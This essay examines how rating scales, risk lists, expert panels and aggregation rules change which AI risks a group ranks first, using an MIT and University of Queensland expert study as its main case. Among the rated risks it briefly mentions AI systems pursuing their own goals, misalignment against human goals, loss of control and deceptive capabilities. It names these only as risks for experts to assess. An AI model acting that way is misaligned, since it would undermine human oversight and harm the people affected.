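# How Rating Scales and Aggregation Rules Shape Which AI Risks Groups Prioritise

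## What a group does when it ranks AI risks

Risk prioritisation means deciding which dangers deserve attention first. The possible risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are many and varied. Fraud with cloned voices and biased loan decisions already happen every day, while a pandemic from a pathogen designed with an AI system's help would have no precedent. Nobody can work on every risk at once, and many of the risks have too little data to rank by counting past cases. Groups such as expert panels, government departments, company risk committees and sometimes members of the public therefore rely on judgement. A prioritisation exercise is any procedure such a group uses to decide which risks come first.

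Governments relied on expert judgement in this way long before AI became a concern. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe one formal method, the Classical Model, which supported decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat and informed work on aviation safety and public health. Exercises on AI have mostly covered the technology as a whole. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest on threats to human survival, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, and surveys of AI researchers have covered AI's dangers in similarly broad terms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the risks with one another. For this study, a project of MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and the University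 of Queensland, they had to settle nearly every question of method that such an exercise raises.

Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then divide their effort in proportion. The absolute ratings matter as well as the order. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and they warn that small changes to their definitions of harm could push a risk across that line. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public page, uses the ratings to argue for stronger controls, enforceable rules, and international coordination on some risks. The researcher Peter Slattery was more cautious about the forecasts, telling Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*: "We're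 not saying these things are definitely going to happen." The study also left out how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so its ranking is not enough to set a budget. A moderate risk that is cheap to fix may deserve money before a severe one that has no fix.

### Probability, severity and expected harm

Probability is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Multiplying them gives expected harm, which is the average harm over many imaginary repetitions of the same period.

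In an invented example, risk A has a 50% chance of killing 100 people over the next five years, and risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Risk A is 500 times as likely, risk B is 10,000 times as severe, and the expected deaths are 50 for A and 1,000 for B. Someone who believes these figures will name A when asked which risk is most likely, and B when asked which would be worst. If asked which "concerns" them most, they could reasonably name either.

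Expected harm is often the natural way to decide between risks, but B ranks first here only because its probability was put at 0.1%. If the true figure is below 0.005%, A has the higher expected harm, and very few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in fifty thousand by thinking about it. When a risk could cause different amounts of harm, its expected harm is the sum over all the possible outcomes. For example, a 20% chance of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths add 20 and 100 expected deaths, for a total of 120, and the less likely outcome again accounts for most of the total.

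### Getting the answers and combining them

Every prioritisation exercise has two steps, elicitation and aggregation. Elicitation means getting a person's judgement in a usable form, such as a rating, a rank or a probability. In a standard definition, the engineer M. Granger Morgan's 2014 slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describe it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". Aggregation means combining many people's answers into one group answer. Changing how either step is done can change the order of the risks even if nobody's beliefs change.

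Even questions that ought to get the same answer can get different ones. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little for the odds, but to pay more attention to the odds when they choose.

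The same thing happened in another experiment in Slovic's review, in which people compared two highway safety programmes. One saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to choose whichever option is better on the most important point, but to fill in a number they have to trade lives against money.

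The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals with cash incentives and a string of other controls, but still found them. Later experimenters did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A panellist who rates AI risks has none of these, and for the gravest risks there is no outcome to learn from. Gambles and road schemes are very different from AI, but Slovic expects the same problem wherever options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He thinks people often have no settled order of preference and form one when asked. If he is right, a questionnaire on AI risks partly shapes the preferences that panellists report.

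Aggregation is easier to pin down, because it is arithmetic. An aggregation rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it, is a function that assigns a group decision to every possible combination of individual answers. The number of such functions is enormous. Three people voting between two options can produce eight combinations of votes, and if the group's decision can be either option or a tie, there are already 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Most are silly, but several sensible ones remain, and they can disagree. Suppose five experts rate two risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

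| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Risk B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

The mean puts B first, but the median, which is the middle rating, puts A first. A also wins a majority vote, since three of the five experts rate it higher than B. The results differ even though nobody has made a mistake, because the mean reflects how alarmed experts 4 and 5 are about B, while the median would be the same if they had rated B at 3.

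### Ratings, rankings and kinds of scale

Those five experts rated the risks. Each judged every risk separately on a fixed scale and could give two risks the same score. Ranking means putting the risks in order. A ranking shows which risks a person places above others but not how large the gaps are, and someone who thinks every risk is trivial can give the same ranking as someone who thinks every risk is disastrous.

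Ratings look as if they carry more information, and how much more depends on the scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what their numbers can bear. On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number and the gaps between numbers have no fixed size. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Centigrade: the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Weights, deaths and dollars all belong there. (Stevens also had a fourth type, the nominal scale, whose numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

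A scale that runs from "negligible" to "catastrophic" is ordinal unless somebody has shown that its steps are equal. Any numbers that keep the levels in order are equally legitimate, so the middle level in the table could count as 3.5 instead of 3. That change raises Risk A's mean to 3.5, leaves B's at 3.2, and moves A into the lead. A has the higher median under either numbering, which is why Stevens lists the median as safe for ordinal scales and the mean as unsafe.

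The problem is worse for expected harm. Multiplying probability by severity level gives 1.0 for both a 50% chance of level 2 harm and a 20% chance of level 5 harm, but these risks are far from equal. In the MIT and Queensland study, level 2 physical harm means injuries without loss of life, and level 5 means more than a million deaths.

Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal ratings often leads to fruitful results, and he did not want to ban it. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), object to using his types as a guide to analysis at all. It seems fair to treat his scheme as a warning. If two risks swap places when a group assigns different numbers to the rating levels but keeps the levels in the same order, the experts' answers alone do not settle which risk ranks higher.

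### Two standards for a good method

If methods disagree, a group needs a reason to prefer one. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of reason. On the epistemic view, there is a right answer independent of the procedure, and a good method tends to find it. On the procedural view, there is no such answer, and the result is good because it came about in the proper way, for instance by treating every participant's view equally. A group ranking AI risks can therefore ask whether a method brings it closer to the truth and whether the method represents the group fairly.

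With only two options, the standards of fairness and accuracy rarely conflict, because both favour majority voting. The fairness argument rests on the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, responds positively to changes in votes and gives a result for every possible combination of votes. The accuracy argument rests on Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. List and Goodin calculate that 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 93% of the time. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, even 1,001 voters produce a correct majority only about 74% of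 the time.

With three or more options, voting methods that seem equally fair can pick different winners. List and Goodin show that even when each person votes for only one option, the correct option is the most likely winner as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one. They also find that with more than about 50 voters, the common voting rules are almost equally accurate, so a group could choose between them on grounds of fairness.

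That result is reassuring, but applying it here requires care. It concerns picking one correct option, which is a simpler task than ranking two dozen risks. It assumes that voters make independent errors, but AI experts read many of the same papers, so their errors may be related. It also assumes that voters tend to favour the correct option. If they tend to favour a wrong one, adding more voters makes the group more likely to choose wrongly.

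A ranking of AI risks also mixes facts with values. Whether AI will contribute to a million deaths by 2030 is a factual question, though a hard one. Saeri and colleagues also had to ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, which no future event will settle. Accuracy is the right test for the probabilities, but fairness is almost the only test for the weights people put on different kinds of harm.

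Even the probabilities are hard to check for accuracy. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on 200 days can count how many were wet. If about 60 were, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A forecast of a catastrophe within five years can be tested only once. Suppose one group puts the chance at 10% and another at 1%, and nothing happens. The first group gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second group by a factor of only 1.1, which does little to settle a tenfold disagreement.

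Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Past records can partly anchor estimates for some of their risks, such as cybercrime. Others, such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own, have no past frequency to start from, and the experts disagreed more about those. To get around this problem, users of the Classical Model test people on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who score well, but this assumes that skill on those questions carries over to ones that can't be checked. Morgan writes in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics there may be no experts who know enough to make informed predictions. This may well be true of some of the AI risks on the list.

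### How the MIT and Queensland study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and gave them a list of 24 AI risks, from toxic content to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all of them.

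For the main question, experts judged how severe each risk would be over the next five years by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A severity rubric defined each level across ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have pictured quite different policies.

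Spreading points across severity levels lets people express doubt that a single rating would hide. One expert might put all 100 points on "substantial", level 3. Another might put 10 on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3.0, but only the second sees any chance of catastrophe. The researchers averaged across experts and reported both the mean severity and the mean probability of catastrophe, so the risks can be ranked in two ways from this one question.

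In a separate question, the experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the same five years, without having to put them in order. The resulting ranking shares only three of its top five with the ranking by mean severity. The two questions differed in their respondents as well as their form, so form alone may not explain the difference. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk, whereas all 272 could choose from the full list when naming their concerns.

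## Drawing up the list of risks and choosing who rates them

Before anyone in the MIT and Queensland study rated a risk, the researchers had to decide what counted as a single risk and which experts would judge it. Both decisions can change a risk's ranking.

For their list, Saeri and colleagues used the classification from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that sorts 1,612 risks from 65 published documents into 24 types. Slattery's team started with an existing scheme and changed it wherever a risk did not fit. The broadest document covered 19 types and the average was 8, so a panel that borrows its list from a typical document cannot rank most of the 24 types. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, but risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in only 5%.

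### Missing branches and split branches

An experiment with car mechanics suggests that an "other risks" box only partly makes up for risks missing from a list. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The tree was for a car that won't start, and its seven branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics divided 100 imagined breakdowns among the branches. A second group did the same with a tree that had three branches missing. The first group had put about 44 breakdowns under those three branches and "all other problems" combined, so the second group should have put about 44 under "all other problems". They put only about 22 there and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

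In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what the "other" branch covers, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could affect a panel that receives an official-looking list of AI risks.

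Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people saw a branch as more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. A risk therefore probably gains more from having its own entry than from being mentioned in another risk's description. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found a similar effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. When people weighted the considerations in a decision, they gave more weight to the parts set out in more detail.

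The general name for this is partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability or importance evenly over whatever categories are given. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. They demonstrated the bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis, who help others make such judgements professionally, showed it.

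Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four experiments with 603 Americans and found the effect again, though it was mostly smaller. Some people judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests a yes-or-no split and a starting point of one half. Others judged the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind and suggests a starting point of one seventh. The two questions mean the same thing, but the median answers were 24% and 15%. For a similar pair of questions about a job applicant, with starting points of one half and one tenth, the medians were 70% and 50%, even though everyone had read part of a letter recommending the applicant. A question about share prices showed no clear effect, and the wording made no detectable difference when people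 chose between bets instead of stating probabilities.

### How much a split can matter

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share for every category. A simple version is:

stated share = w × (1 / number of categories) + (1 − w) × belief

Here w measures how strongly people are pulled towards an equal split, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (they ignore their own beliefs). Suppose w is 0.4 and experts divide 100% among four possible answers to the question "What is the main danger from AI?" They believe there is a 20% chance that it is loss of control and a 28% chance that it is cyberattacks. The organisers then replace loss of control with three narrower categories, making six in all.

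| | Belief | Stated share with four categories | Stated share with six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 20% | 22% | 32% (three entries combined) |
| Cyberattacks | 28% | 26.8% | 23.5% |

If the organisers add the three parts of loss of control back together, it overtakes cyberattacks, although nobody's beliefs have changed. If they rank all six entries separately, the parts get about 10.7% each on average, and cyberattacks stay well ahead. Splitting a risk can therefore raise or lower its rank, depending on how the organisers report the results.

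*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models how people arrive at probabilities and suggests where w might come from. In this model, a person thinks of some cases and combines them with a starting assumption that all categories are equally likely. If they treat each of four categories as having already come up once, and then think of six cases, the starting assumption supplies 4 of the 10 cases and w is 0.4. If they think of 36 cases instead, w is only 0.1. This fits the finding that knowledge weakens the bias. The model also implies that the list most influences judgements of unprecedented risks, for which few cases come to mind.

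### Broad and narrow entries among the 24 risks

The formula does not apply directly to the MIT and Queensland severity ratings because each risk had its own 100 points, so giving points to one risk did not leave fewer for another. How the list divides the risks still matters, because a broad entry covers more ways for things to go wrong.

One entry in the study covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, which made it one of the highest risks in the study. If it consisted of three independent dangers with equal chances, each would need a chance of only about 7.5% to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.925³ is about 0.21. Listed separately, all three would have been among the lowest risks, below the 10% mark that 18 of the 24 reached, even though the experts'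 views were the same.

Misinformation, by contrast, has several entries. "False information" covers what AI systems spread by accident, "loss of consensus reality" covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared picture of the world, and "disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns as well as surveillance. In the question on top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by disinformation and influence with 22.1% and loss of consensus reality with 21.6%. Those two misinformation entries may have split the vote, as similar candidates can in an election. If they had been one entry, and everyone who picked either had picked it, it would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people had picked both. It would have come first unless nearly four-fifths of those who chose loss of consensus reality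 had also chosen disinformation and influence.

However, the weapons and cyberattacks entry also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but they accept that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both entries. The two risks received the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, and almost the same chance of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%. The raters may well have pictured many of the same disasters for both, and adding the two scores would then count those disasters twice.

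"Competitive dynamics", which also scored 3.49, overlaps with other entries in a different way. It refers to a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Those systems would then cause the harm, much of which would fit under other entries. The researchers chose this taxonomy partly because its designers had aimed for distinct entries that together covered everything, but it is hard to keep causes and their effects separate on a single list.

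Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that broad entries may hide important distinctions, but they did not split them further because the extra work would have been too much for experts in a three-round study. Experts already had to give 38 answers for each risk: 10 severity figures (five levels in two scenarios), vulnerability and responsibility ratings for seven types of people and organisations, and vulnerability ratings for 14 industries. The average expert covered about eight risks, which means more than 300 answers, not counting written comments. Splitting every entry in two would have doubled that total.

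They suggest that later work could examine the narrower risks within each of the highest-priority risks. This would take much less work than splitting every risk, but a risk that ranked low because the first list had divided it too finely would not be reconsidered.

### A different panel for every risk

Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Participants declared their own fields of expertise, which determined their panels. The panels ranged from 34 people rating environmental harm to 163 rating lack of transparency, meaning the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

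Participants therefore selected themselves twice, first by joining and then by choosing their fields. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities. If this raised every score equally, the ratings would be too high but the ranking of risks would stay the same, whereas the ranking could be distorted if some fields attracted more worried experts than others.

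A small imbalance in who rates each risk could change the ranking. Suppose worried experts rate a danger at 3.7 and calmer experts rate the same danger at 3.1. A panel with equal numbers of each gives an average of 3.40, and a panel with 60% worried experts gives 3.46. That difference of 0.06 is larger than the one between the first and fifth risks in the severity ranking, which scored 3.49 and 3.44. When different people rated the risks, we can't tell from differences this small which risk is worse.

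The study's confidence intervals, which are meant to reflect chance variation in who took part, do not correct for this. A large panel reduces random error, but its average will still be skewed if it attracts too many worriers. A small panel can be skewed in the same way and also has more random error. Other things being equal, the random error in an average from 34 people is about twice as large as in one from 163. This matters for one of the study's main findings, that five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations. One of the five is environmental harm, and its 12% estimate comes from the smallest panel.

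There is still a good case for using separate panels. If everyone had rated everything, the 238 people who had not claimed expertise in environmental harm would have outvoted the 34 who had. Their ratings might have reflected whatever they had last read in the news, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people with less knowledge rely more on the categories they are given. Each expert would also have faced about three times as many questions. Separate panels seem a reasonable way to estimate how bad each risk is, and their ratings can support conclusions about large differences between risks, but they are much less suited to deciding which of two closely rated risks should come first.

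### Checking the list and the panels

A group can test its list in a pilot by merging and splitting entries. Half the participants, chosen at random, might see "weapons and cyberattacks" as one entry, while the other half see cyberattacks, biological weapons and other weapons separately. If the two versions produce different rankings, the organisers can redraw the entries or publish both rankings. A small pilot will detect only large effects, so it may be better to run the comparison in the main survey, where randomly assigning two versions takes little extra work.

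Pilot participants can also sort a dozen invented incidents under the entries on the risk list. If they disagree about where an AI-assisted bioweapon belongs, the final panel will probably disagree too. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while completing a draft survey, and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe as a result. Such a session could easily include a sorting task.

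Asking for ranges instead of single probabilities does not reliably remove partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities and still showed it. Clemen and Ulu's model suggests a better approach, and they found preliminary evidence that a method based on it works. In the earlier example, an expert could give the chance that the main danger is "cyberattacks or loss of control", and then the chance that it is cyberattacks. Both are yes-or-no questions, so both answers contain the same pull towards one half. With w at 0.4, the answers are 48.8% and 36.8%. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the pull and leaves 12% for loss of control, which is 60% of the true belief of 20%. Every other category shrinks by the same factor, so rescaling the differences to add up to 100% recovers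 the original beliefs. The drawback is the number of extra questions, which would be hard to justify for 24 risks.

For the panels, the simplest check is to have everyone rate a few of the same risks. Suppose one panel gives its own risk 3.6 and a shared risk 3.4, while another gives its own risk 3.4 and the shared risk 3.0. The first panel's risk has the higher score, but it is only 0.2 above the shared risk, while the second panel's is 0.4 above. Comparing scores this way adjusts for panels that are stricter or more lenient in general, but not for people who are alarmed only about their own field. Anyone can look for that second problem in the public MIT and Queensland data by checking whether people who had declared expertise in a risk named it as a top concern more often than everyone else did.

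## Rating severity on a scale with few levels

Once a group has chosen its risks and its panel, it needs a scale for how bad each risk would be. Most groups use a coarse scale, which has only a few levels, such as five steps from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They define the levels in a severity rubric, as the MIT and Queensland study did. Coarse scales are quick to use and easy to explain, but very different risks can share a level, and arithmetic on the level numbers can rank risks in the wrong order.

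### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. The group first decides where each level starts and gives every cell a priority, usually shown by a colour: green for acceptable, yellow for keep watching, and red for act now. It then judges the likelihood and severity of each risk, finds the matching cell, and starts work on the risks in red cells. Many groups also number the levels and multiply the two numbers, so a risk at likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12.

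The British government uses a five-by-five matrix in its National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious dangers facing the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) lists the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Officials place each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A new pandemic that makes up to half the population ill and a failure of the water supply are both rated "catastrophic" with a 5–25% chance, so they share a cell and readers can't tell from the matrix which is worse.

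### Range compression and reversed rankings

A severity scale with few levels can give risks of very different sizes the same rating, a problem usually called range compression. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, estimates that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

The problem is worst at the top level, which has no upper limit. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that used risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, gives the example of a matrix whose top level starts at $20 million. A loss just above that gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

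Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox based on an American military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the ounce is rated as negligible damage and the 10 pounds as more severe, so the first fault gets medium priority and the second gets high. The small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

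Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when more likely risks tend to be less severe. For example, a simple matrix might split probability at 50% and losses at $50 million, then rate a risk as low if it is below both thresholds, medium if it is above only one, and high if it is above both.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | Low |
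| Risk Y | 70% | $10 million | $7 million | Medium |
| Risk Z | 10% | $70 million | $7 million | Medium |

X ranks last, although its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. For comparing X with Y, this ranking is worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since everyday ones tend to be much milder than unprecedented ones.

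Even the direction of the numbering can change which risk comes first. Most of the papers that Thomas and his colleagues reviewed gave the worst level the highest number, but five of the 30 gave it the lowest. Suppose risk P has the highest of five likelihood levels and the lowest of five severity levels, and risk Q is in the middle on both. If 5 is the worst level, P scores 5 × 1 = 5 and Q scores 3 × 3 = 9, so Q comes first. If 1 is the worst level, P scores 1 × 5 = 5 and Q again scores 9, but P comes first because a lower score now means a bigger risk. Thomas and his colleagues also found that a small change in where the levels start could greatly change the ranking.

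These reversals happen because level numbers show only the order of the levels, as Stevens warned. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", yet multiplying seems reasonable once someone replaces the words with a 3 and a 1.

### What Cox proved

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it is at least right about the extremes. His results assume that the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its impact, with both scales starting at zero. A blog post that explains the proofs, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), sets out three conditions:

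- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose probability and impact both rise cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** a cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. The rule for green cells is the mirror image, and other cells get an intermediate colour.

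Under weak consistency alone, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose two neighbouring cells cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1, and the green one ends at an impact of 0.5, where the red one begins. A green risk with a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.49 has a size of 0.47, while a red risk with a probability of 0.55 and an impact of 0.51 has a size of only 0.28. A matrix therefore needs at least a third colour to separate red from green. Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the lowest row or column, because those contain risks with a probability or impact close to zero.

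With all three conditions, the lowest row and column must be green, and the next row and column cannot be red. If the levels are equally wide, this leaves only one way to apply three colours to a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix. The four-by-four version looks like this:

| Probability | Impact 0–0.25 | Impact 0.25–0.5 | Impact 0.5–0.75 | Impact 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
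| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix misranks some risks, because only red risks are guaranteed to be larger than green ones. A risk with a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.24 is green, while one with 0.3 for both is yellow, even though the first has a size of 0.23 and the second only 0.09.

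The rule about the lowest row can prevent unlikely catastrophes from being rated red. A 0.1% chance of killing a million people falls in the lowest band of the British likelihood scale. That band also includes chances of one in a billion, so a matrix that satisfies weak consistency can't have any red cells in that row. A group that wants to treat such a risk as a top priority needs more bands at the bottom of its scale, or a different tool.

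### From severity levels to an average

The 100-point question in the MIT and Queensland study avoided some of these problems, because it combined likelihood and severity in one answer. The levels themselves were still coarse. These are four of the rubric's ten areas of harm, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Slight irregularities at most |
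| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
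| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global collapse of democracy or "authoritarian lock-in" |

A disaster that kills 150 people and one that kills 900,000 are both rated "severe". "Catastrophic" covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction.

The researchers calculated mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. The step from 4 to 5 therefore counts the same as the step from 1 to 2, though it can mean millions more deaths. The table illustrates this with two invented risks. Its last column assumes that a substantial harm kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million.

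| | Distribution of points | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 70% substantial, 30% severe | 3.3 | 0% | About 3,000 |
| Risk B | 80% negligible, 20% catastrophic | 1.8 | 20% | 2 million |

By mean severity, A is far worse. By expected deaths, B is more than 600 times as bad.

The reversal depends partly on the assumed death tolls. If every severe harm killed a million people and every catastrophe only slightly more, A would have about 300,000 expected deaths and B about 200,000, so A would be worse. B would become worse if the average catastrophe killed more than about 1.5 million. Since the catastrophic level has no upper limit, B seems much more likely to be worse, but the rubric alone does not establish that it is.

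A mean level is still useful as a rough guide to the typical scale of harm, because each level covers harms many times larger than the one below. It is a poor guide to the average amount of harm, which depends mostly on rare disasters.

### How the study's ranking changes

The study's real distributions are much less extreme than A and B, but the choice of measure still matters. Saeri and colleagues report these figures for the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

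| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but experts gave about five more of their 100 points to catastrophe for dangerous capabilities, although the confidence intervals overlap. Competitive dynamics must therefore have more points at the levels just below catastrophic, or fewer at the bottom of the scale. Power centralisation has a lower mean than competitive dynamics but a higher chance of catastrophe.

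False information drops the most when risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity. At least six risks have a higher chance of catastrophe, including two outside the top five by mean severity. These are governance failure, meaning laws and oversight that can't keep up with AI, at about 14%, and AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals, at about 17% under business as usual. The misalignment figure is calculated from its 9% chance with pragmatic mitigations, which was 8 points lower than under business as usual. A group that picked five priorities by mean severity would therefore include false information and leave out misalignment, while a group that picked five by chance of catastrophe would leave out false information.

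The project presents its results in more than one way. The paper's list of the five most severe risks uses the mean, while MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a page on the project's website, sorts risks by their catastrophe figures by default. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots each risk's mean severity against its chance of causing substantial or worse harm. Both axes come from the same five numbers, although the chart looks like a risk matrix. Ranking by the chance of substantial or worse harm would also favour the wrong risk in the invented example, since A is certain to cause at least substantial harm and B has only a 20% chance.

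### Comparing deaths, dollars and democracy

A severity rubric also treats some harms of different kinds as equally bad. In this one, the implied dollar value of a death varies across the scale. At the bottom of the severe level, 100 deaths are equivalent to $100 million, or $1 million each. At the top of that level, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. At the bottom of the catastrophic level, each death is equivalent to $100,000.

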